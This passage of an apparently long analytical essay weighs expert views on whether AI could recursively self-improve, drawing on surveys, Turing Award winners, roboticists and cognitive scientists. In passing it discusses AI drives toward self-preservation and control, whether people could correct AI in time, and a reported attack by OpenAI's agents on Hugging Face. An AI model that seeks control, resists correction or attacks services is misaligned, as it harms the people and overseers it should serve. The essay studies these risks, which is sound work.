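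The mathematics supports Hayes on the practical point. Schmidhuber proposed to start a Gödel machine with a search method of Hutter's, which solves any well-defined problem x in a time of at most

(1 + ε) × t(x) + c.

Here t(x) is the time that the fastest provably correct program would need, ε is any small positive number, and c is a constant that depends on the type of problem but not on its size. For large enough problems c hardly matters, so the method is almost as fast as the best possible program. But c can be enormous. If it were 10⁵⁰ steps (an invented figure), a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the constant is a serious obstacle because many real-world problems are too small to make it negligible. The theorem shows that an ideal method exists, but it can't be used to predict when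 anyone could build a useful approximation.

### The comparison with atomic physics

Another commenter compared the sceptics to the physicists of 1930 and wrote that almost all of those physicists dismissed the atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford, who had split the atom, did not believe anyone could make a bomb from it. Leo Szilard, one of the few exceptions, patented the idea.

The history fits the comparison less well. In 1930 nobody knew of a particle that could enter one nucleus after another and set off a chain reaction. James Chadwick discovered such a particle, the neutron, in 1932. In September 1933 Rutherford called the hope of atomic power "moonshine", and he was right about the methods he had in mind, because firing charged particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of a chain reaction the same month and applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know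 which element would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the evidence of uranium fission until December 1938.

Szilard's success shows that a leading specialist can be wrong about a whole technology when judging it by the methods known at the time. It doesn't show that outsiders should overrule specialists, because Szilard was also a physicist, who understood why Rutherford's methods would fail and saw that neutrons might avoid the problem. Hayes also judged a technology by the methods known at the time. He concluded that the probability of useful self-modification was zero because nobody had demonstrated it, which justified only a low estimate for the near future.

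In 2012 the supporters of an intelligence explosion had an ideal design that nobody could run, which put them in a worse position than Szilard, who had a physical process that laboratories could look for. The commenter had also picked a case in which the pessimists were wrong. Someone replied with the example of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms and rules. Kurt Gödel later proved that no such system could capture even all the truths of arithmetic. Since anyone can find a historical case for either side, it is more useful to ask whether the sceptic has a reason that would still hold if someone invented a new method.

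### What language models did to the distinction

In 2017 researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation, a narrow task. Companies then built general-purpose systems by training much larger transformers to predict text, without building a Gödel machine. These systems came from ordinary machine learning, the field whose specialists the commenters had wanted to discount.

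This history shows that Hayes was right about the formal models, but it counts against his claim that AI advances slowly and steadily, with no "magic bullets". The systems that Chan and colleagues describe can run experiments and write up the results. They do not rewrite themselves in the way Hayes had in mind, but they can help to build their successors, which is all that recursive self-improvement requires.

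Legg's record is better. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had learned rather than been programmed with. By 2019 researchers had separate learned systems for these abilities but had not combined them. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, describe pictures, play video games and control a robot arm. Gato was close to what Legg had described, though it came about three years late and lacked hearing. His own company built it, which makes the forecast a little less impressive, but few people in 2011 would have predicted it. Legg belonged to both of the supposedly separate fields, which may have helped.

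Researchers still disagree about whether the new systems are general. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Changing standards like his make old surveys hard to interpret, because a researcher who said in 2019 that AGI was decades away may have meant something that already exists.

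The old distinction now matters less than the particular work a specialist does, even among people whom newspaper readers would all call AI experts. Someone who trains large language models has direct experience of the systems that might automate AI research. Someone who builds fraud detectors for a bank uses the same mathematics but lacks that experience. Hayes's knowledge of how to represent facts gives him no special insight into why a transformer fails.

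Even direct experience of AI research has limits as a guide to self-improving AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then at AI development itself. They disagreed about what would happen once AI became an autonomous developer, a stage on which nobody has had feedback. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than laboratory staff.

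### Field's survey of 111 experts

A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, bears on Rayhawk's suspicion that unconcerned experts lack knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents rated their knowledge of four machine-learning concepts and four AI-safety concepts. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short passage.

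The answers fell into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts.

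The clusters are tendencies, and many people belong to neither. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably do so if they take the danger seriously but find the public debate exaggerated.

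Respondents did lack knowledge of safety concepts, but the paper's abstract overstates how much. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept. The true share is more than 37%, because some of the 63% had heard of it too. By comparison, 33% had never heard of, or had only heard of, the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values.

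A bigger problem is the small number of safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. The reported shares for each profession fit 86 answers better than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. All nine average scores for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), so those averages probably come from seven people.

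On a scale from 1 to 5, the seven safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Even seven people can affect a correlation a great deal if their answers are extreme. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation is weak, with one answer accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other.

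If, for example, the safety researchers rated their knowledge of the concept two points higher than everyone else did, and knowledge and concern were unrelated among the others, the full sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.15. Most of the reported correlation could therefore come from the difference between seven people who had chosen to work on AI safety and everyone else.

Another result holds up better. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. About 25 people were familiar with the concept, so the 15% is about four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was too low. If all seven knew the concept, leaving them out would raise the share from 15% to just over 20%, still well below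 41%. But with so few people, two or three different answers would change the result substantially.

### Does ignorance cause unconcern?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but it is just as plausible that scepticism comes first and leads to the unfamiliarity. People who already worry about AI read about it, apply for safety fellowships and learn terms like "instrumental convergence" there, while those who find the worry silly have no reason to look them up. A survey taken at one moment cannot determine which came first.

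The reading experiment comes closer to testing whether ignorance is the main cause of unconcern, because it assigned texts at random. Respondents read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings should have increased concern more than the magazine article did. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different texts produced similar reactions.

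This is slight evidence against the ignorance theory, but the test was weak. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes of reading would not change the mind of someone who needs a term's worth of argument.

Although 70% of academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, they averaged 3.35 on whether drives for self-preservation and control would emerge, compared with 3.71 for safety researchers. The gap was much larger on whether the risks are overstated. Many researchers seem to accept the central idea without knowing its name, so learning the term would not give them a new reason for concern.

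The two groups differed a lot on whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. Someone who thinks current methods won't come close to producing such a system can understand every safety argument and still not worry much about the risk. Respondents answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed, so some may have changed their minds since.

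The ignorance argument can also be made against the people who are concerned. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand the technology. Neither version is convincing without evidence that people change their minds when they learn what they were missing. A better study would record researchers' views, randomly assign some to a serious course on AI safety and others to one on machine learning, and ask for their views again a year later.

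### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

A lack of knowledge about machine learning cannot explain the best-known disagreement about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. All three have contributory expertise in the technology behind today's AI and have had years to hear one another's arguments. Hinton and Bengio think this technology could lead to catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken.

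Hinton and Bengio co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, so their latest shared position is that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper urges governments to act. Because the paper has more than 20 authors, it does not show how likely each of them thinks an intelligence explosion is, and Hinton and Bengio became concerned in different ways.

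Hinton began warning publicly about AI in 2023, when he left Google. Part of his argument comes from his own field. Many copies of one neural network can learn from different data and then combine their learning by averaging the strengths of their connections, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing. He therefore expects digital intelligence to overtake ours. He also argues from instrumental convergence that capable systems would seek control, but his Turing Award gives him no special authority there. In 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child, and admitted he didn't know how.

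Bengio puts more weight on how companies train AI to act on its own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. Hayes told Kruel that he imagined superintelligent AI in a similar way, as an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and wants nothing, and he saw no danger in it. Bengio agrees that such a system would be much safer, but he thinks that developers have to design it deliberately and that the industry is building something else. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which counts against Hayes's prediction.

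LeCun disputes an earlier step in the argument, that language models can lead to human-like intelligence. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), he said at a lecture in Paris in September 2026 that they are very limited and not a viable path to it. He favours "world models", which learn an internal representation of their surroundings and use it to predict what will happen, rather than predicting the next word. In The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that language models are becoming very good at writing code but denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after a mathematician had announced a proof, found with the help of the AI model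 Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, LeCun joked that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

LeCun may be right about driving and still be wrong about the risk. The recent version of Good's argument requires only AI that can do AI research, and much of that work is writing code. LeCun's concession about code therefore matters more to the argument than his joke about cars. He could reply that research may depend on solving new problems without prior training, which is how he defines intelligence. The Riemann proof, if it holds up, is evidence against this reply, though weaker if the mathematician supplied the decisive ideas.

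LeCun founded the company AMI Labs to build world models and has raised $1.03 billion for it. If he succeeds, he will have produced the kind of general intelligence that he says language models cannot reach, and the question of whether it can be controlled will arise again. The company promises "controllable and safe" systems, but nobody can yet test that promise on a world model with human-level intelligence, so LeCun is arguing from the system's design, just as Hinton and Bengio do.

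LeCun also attacks the motives of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has called for a slower race. In Paris, LeCun said such warnings are partly meant to make the company look ethical, and he spoke of an enormous superiority complex. But LeCun has raised a billion dollars for a rival approach, so he also gains if people believe that language models are a dead end. Motives are a reason to check an argument more carefully, and all of these arguments can be checked without knowing anyone's motives.

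Their shared expertise lets each of the three judge how a network learns. It helps less in predicting which research programme will succeed, and it helps little in judging whether people could control the result. LeCun's claim about language models, the part of the argument closest to his own field, can at least be tested. It will be proved wrong if systems built on language models begin to produce major advances in AI without human researchers.

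## What do robotics and cognitive science say about how far AI can go?

Roboticists have spent half a century watching machines fail at driving, walking and picking things up, which is the history behind LeCun's joke about an AI that still cannot drive. Cognitive scientists study the human abilities that AI is supposed to match. People cite both fields mainly on whether machines can reach and pass human ability. That question matters most for the first link in the chain, the claim that AI can do AI research.

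### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that our senses and movements evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning isn't very hard in itself and only seems hard because we are new to it.

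If Moravec's paradox holds, machines should master AI research before they can fold laundry, because that research consists largely of writing code and interpreting results. A robot's failure to clear a table is therefore little evidence about whether AI can improve AI, though people often cite such failures to calm fears about AI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers focus on the tasks that interest them, such as football (easy for people, hard for machines) and searching the web (the reverse). They overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as deciphering a lost script or predicting share prices.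 Leaving out those two groups creates the pattern. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

He instead distinguishes between closed and open domains. Machines reason well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and a program gets immediate feedback on millions of attempts. They do worse in open domains such as law, where nobody can score a million arguments quickly. AI research involves both kinds of work, since coding gives quick feedback but choosing research questions does not.

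The results of 2025 and 2026 fit Moravec's original observation, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, while household robots still struggle with stairs. They also fit Narayanan's distinction, because a computer can check code. But they count against his claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, at least in mathematics, where some systems now outperform nearly everyone. It is still unclear whether AI will do the same in open domains.

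### From a demonstration to a product

Roboticists have a lot of experience with machines that work in demonstrations but fail in use. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots task by task for reliability, speed, cost and whether a skill carried over to new objects and places. The table shows five of the industrial tasks.

| Task | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
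| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, according to interviews with roboticists | In commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate in an uncut one-hour demonstration, at a quarter of human speed | Works in the laboratory |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | About 52% average success across one company's set of hard tasks | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
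| Connecting cables inside a PC | 100% success with four rigid connectors, at 27 seconds each; nobody has tried the whole task | Severe limits even in the laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | One robot positions planks while a person does all the screwing | Early research |

Warehouse picking succeeds partly because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Rivière and Denain found that robots rarely show they can transfer a skill to a new setting, and that this is the main obstacle to wider use. One robot that could turn a key, for instance, had probably trained on those same locks.

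Small error rates also compound over many steps. A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. A machine with either error rate can produce the one successful run needed for a demonstration.

Rare events are another problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up until stationary taxis blocked junctions. The service had looked fully automatic because staff could normally keep up with the requests.

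Not all of this applies directly to AI research. A system can be useful long before it is reliable if its errors do little harm and are easy to detect. An AI agent that fails in nine out of ten attempts to speed up a program is still useful if a test can identify the attempt that worked, but a robot that drops nine out of ten patients is not, because its errors injure people. The lesson from robotics applies better to the fourth link, the claim that people cannot correct AI in time. A safeguard has to work in rare situations that nobody has tested, and a successful demonstration is poor evidence that it will.

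### Brooks's case against alarm

Rodney Brooks is the best-known roboticist among the sceptics. He directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". He thought that because we can infer wider competence when a person performs a task well, we wrongly make the same inference about machines. A chess program, for example, beats every human player but can't explain to a pupil why a move is good.

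Brooks gave a longer version of this argument in *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2017. Someone who tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a baby could play. The image-labelling systems of the time could not answer such questions. Today's models, which accept both pictures and text, answer them easily. Brooks was right about the systems he described, but the example no longer supports scepticism about AI in general. His warning against inferring broad competence from one skill still applies, because current models go wrong where a person with the same strengths would not, as GPT-6's debugging failures show.

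Brooks also criticizes careless extrapolation. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone of 2017 had 256. The doubling stopped once the device could hold anyone's music collection, so an exponential trend can end without hitting a physical limit. The example is a weak guide to AI, though, because a company that already has a good AI researcher still has strong reason to want a better one. The results of 2025 and 2026 show that progress continued after deep learning's first successes, which Brooks had called "an isolated event", but not how long it will last.

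He also argues that dangerous machines will not arrive suddenly. Less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come before any malevolent superintelligence, and people would adjust. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face looks like the kind of early trouble he had in mind. But an early warning doesn't settle the disagreement, because his argument assumes that people will have time between one generation of machines and the next, and believers in an intelligence explosion deny that.

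In recent years Brooks has focused mainly on how long technology takes to spread. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) separates research, hype, large-scale use and changes to the whole economy. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987. He rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo was licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

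Slow adoption is good evidence against predictions that robots will soon fill every factory. It has much less bearing on recursive self-improvement, because a laboratory that builds a better research system can start using it the same day, without waiting for hospitals or car makers to buy it. Slow adoption elsewhere would matter later, because a hostile system would find it harder to do damage if there were few robots to control.

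### How good is Brooks's record?

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. Few people in this debate have made their predictions so easy for the public to check. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

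Progress in robotics has indeed been slow. Brooks had predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house before 2025, and he now doubts that one will this decade. No one had shown a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home and handle even a single step, either. In a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks ruled on seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open.

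The form of Brooks's predictions makes them easier to get right. Of the 20 forecasts in his table on robotics and AI, 13 give a "no earlier than" date and one says "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. All 14 turn out right if progress is slow enough, even if the event never happens. Brooks deserves credit for them because they contradicted many confident promises of the time, but they can't show whether he is good at spotting rapid change.

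His best prediction about rapid change was that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the work behind it. He counts large language models as that thing, and the key paper had appeared in 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He also describes them as deep-learning networks with many more layers, so another judge might not accept that they go beyond deep learning. He marks himself as too optimistic for expecting conversational agents with long-term context by 2025, but some chatbots already kept notes about their users by then, and a more generous judge might have called that a success.

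Brooks knows the value of staying within his field. In 2018 he almost predicted that Bitcoin would crash to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in its price. Even in hardware, he did not foresee SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket going from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. None of his 20 robotics and AI forecasts concerns AI doing AI research. His forecasting record is a reason to trust him on when a robot will help an elderly person out of bed, but only a weak reason to trust him on whether software could speed up its own development. He grants that coding assistants have made real progress in what he calls a narrow field, but that field is the most important one for self-improving AI.

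### Moravec expected machines to surpass us

Like Brooks, Moravec worked on robots that were hard to build, but he came to a very different conclusion. Moravec (1999) predicted in *Robot* that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He welcomed this and regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs.

His forecast rested on a calculation about computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought engineers understood best. He estimated that it detects about a million edges or movements, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes

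1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number and got 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. This was a good forecast. A top gaming graphics card from 2022 performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, though one of these operations isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions.

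The hardware arrived roughly on time, but robots with human skills did not. Moravec had allowed for some delay, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that machines with this much power would begin to rival human intelligence only by 2050. Still, the gap shows that raw speed is not enough. The hardware estimate also doesn't cover the computation needed to *train* a system, on which AI companies now spend enormous sums.

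Moravec also expected machine intelligence to develop from the bottom up, in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he proposed building robots this way and said the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Language models are strong evidence against this order, because they learned to write code and prove theorems from text without first learning to walk or see.

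Experience with robots doesn't determine a person's view of superhuman AI, since Brooks and Moravec both have it and disagree completely. Brooks extrapolates from how long it takes to make products work, and Moravec from how fast computers improve.

### Does self-improvement need robots?

In Kruel's interview series, Brandon Rohrer, a mechanical engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave a probability below 1% that a human-level AI would quickly modify itself to reach massively superhuman intelligence. He also put the probability of human extinction through badly done AI below 1%. He was not sceptical about human-level AI itself, giving it a 50% chance by 2052. He called his answers wild guesses with no scientific basis, so they add little evidence.

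David Plaisted, a computer science professor at the University of North Carolina, gave no numerical estimate but said rapid self-improvement would require a lot from robots, which would have to build hardware or modify their own. If he was right, what roboticists have learned about slow progress in their field would also apply to an intelligence explosion.

One reply is that AI can improve itself through software, without robots. An AI system can write a better training method, test it on existing computers and use the result to train its successor, while people keep building the chips. Plaisted partly anticipated this when he added that the machines might also modify their software, though he thought it "a far out possibility" at the time.

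AI systems now help to develop their successors while people in factories still make the hardware, which counts against the idea that robots have to come first. But this does not prove that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, because experiments use computing power, and a laboratory that runs out of chips must wait for someone to make more. Judging how severe that limit would be requires models of the research feedback loop, and roboticists have no special knowledge of that question.

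### Walsh's survey of AI experts, roboticists and the public

If working with physical machines made people more cautious about AI, roboticists as a group should expect human-level machines later than other AI researchers do. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, allows a comparison. In January and February 2017 he surveyed three groups:

- 200 authors from two leading AI conferences;
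- 101 roboticists, who were either authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of a professional society for robotics;
- 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, who had followed a link in an article about a poker program that beat top players.

The respondents first sorted 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation within two decades. They then estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning a computer that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median estimates were as follows.

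| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two groups of experts gave almost the same dates for high-level machine intelligence, while the readers expected it more than 20 years earlier. The answers about jobs followed the same pattern. Roboticists considered an average of 29.0 occupations to be at risk, AI experts 31.1 and readers 36.5. The difference between the two expert groups was small enough to be due to chance.

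Two of the medians, 2109 and 2118, are more precise than the survey allowed. Respondents chose from a list whose last dated option was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". Walsh calculated medians by interpolating between dates, but the list had no date beyond 2100, so it is safer to read both as "some time after 2100".

The readers were not a representative sample of the public either. At least 85% had a degree, and they had just read an article about a machine beating people at poker, which may have made them expect faster progress. The article also discussed a well-known study of jobs at risk, and the readers' median of 37 occupations matched that study's figure.

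Walsh's survey does not support the idea that working in robotics makes people unusually sceptical. It also can't show whose forecasts were right, because they were about most professions, including plumbing and nursing, and rapid progress in coding and mathematics since 2017 hardly tests them. Walsh did not ask about self-improvement or catastrophe, and someone who expected robots to be able to do plumbing in 2090 could consistently have expected AI research to be automated in 2030.

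### Mitchell's four fallacies

Cognitive scientists who doubt that AI will soon match people tend to argue that we misunderstand intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and machines form concepts and analogies, describes four common mistakes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

The first mistake is to assume that progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The second is to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The third is to describe programs in human terms. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", people will believe that a program which passes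 it comprehends what it reads. The fourth is to think that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, when human thought may depend on having a body, emotions and a culture.

The first point now looks the weakest, because training on the narrow task of predicting text produced language models that can do much else. These models have not reached general intelligence, but they have got much further than the comparison to a monkey trying to reach the Moon suggested. The warning about names still holds. An "AI scientist" that writes a paper good enough for a workshop may lack much of what we expect of a scientist, and we can only find out by looking more closely at its work.

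Mitchell's point about bodies and emotions now looks weak as a claim about what machines can do in mathematics and code, where systems without bodies perform extremely well. She also uses it against the picture of a superintelligent machine that pursues a single goal with perfect rationality and no common sense. She thinks nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that such rationality can exist apart from the emotions and culture that shape our goals. That is evidence about humans, the only highly intelligent agents psychologists have been able to study. Recent results don't settle whether a machine's goals and intelligence can be separated in this way.

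### Marcus's objections to deep learning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In an early experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A child would have grasped the rule "repeat what you see" and applied it to anything. Marcus concluded that such networks learn patterns within the range of their examples and do not reliably learn abstract rules.

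In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, and answers that nobody can fully trust. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary computer programs do.

A 2025 dispute shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested AI systems on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became large enough, and Marcus presented this as support for what he had long argued. Critics replied that the test partly measured whether the systems could produce very long answers. A tower of n discs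 needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, and the systems had to write out every move within a length limit. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. The systems could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs, which suggests that they had the rule but couldn't reliably carry it out move by move.

The following month, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorised the answers, and later systems have gone well beyond school competitions. These results count against any strong claim that deep learning can't handle unfamiliar problems. Marcus's complaint about reliability holds up better, since capable models still make errors that a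 careful beginner would avoid.

Marcus can also say that the industry has come round to his position, because many of the best systems now run code and use other symbolic tools. He may be right, but this makes his argument less reassuring. If a hybrid system can do AI research, the risk is the same as if a pure neural network could. Marcus also thinks unreliable AI is dangerous, which is partly why he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

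### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

François Chollet, the engineer who created the widely used deep-learning software Keras, disputed Good's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He holds that there is no such thing as intelligence in general, and that a mind is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not be able to control its arms, and a child who grows up without human contact does not acquire normal human abilities.

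Chollet then argues that a person's surroundings limit what their intelligence can achieve. Most people with exceptional IQ scores do not make exceptional discoveries. Scientists depend on books, instruments and colleagues, so much of human intelligence is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains. A machine with a better brain would therefore soon run into limits elsewhere. He adds that science already improves itself, since its results make further research easier. In his view, it has still advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

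Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, replied the same year by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become a scientist, so brains matter a great deal even when the surroundings are the same. Human brains also turned out to be good at nuclear physics, though they evolved without any need for it, so an ability adapted to one environment can still work in many others.

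Both men have a point, and their points are compatible. Chollet shows that a brilliant mind alone in an empty room would achieve little. But the system in the recent version of the argument would have a laboratory's computers and code, and nearly everything researchers have published. Chollet's argument works better as a reason to ask which resource would run out first.

The successes of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence against this argument, because the systems achieved them in very favourable surroundings, with good tools and plenty of computing power. They bear more on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. To test this, he published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. AI systems did badly for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored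 about 76% under the contest's cost limit in December 2024. Later systems have scored higher. These results count against the view that AI can only repeat skills it has practised, but they don't show whether a system that learns quickly could keep improving itself.

### Is human-like AI computationally intractable?

The most ambitious argument from cognitive science rests on a claimed mathematical proof. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that nobody can create human-like cognition by learning from data within a feasible amount of time. They accept that a machine with human-like cognition is possible in principle, but claim that finding it would take more computation than anyone will ever have.

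They imagine an engineer with any learning method she likes and a perfect source of examples. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her method must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves acceptably slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that depends on the size n of the situation. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do a little better than that.

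The proof shows that a method that always achieves this quickly could also solve a problem known to be very hard. The problem is to distinguish data that some short program reproduces perfectly from data on which no short program beats chance. A quick solution to it would give quick solutions to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that solving every NP problem quickly is impossible.

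The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Problems in NP have no quick general solution, even for a computer that makes random choices. Nobody has proved this, but few experts doubt it.
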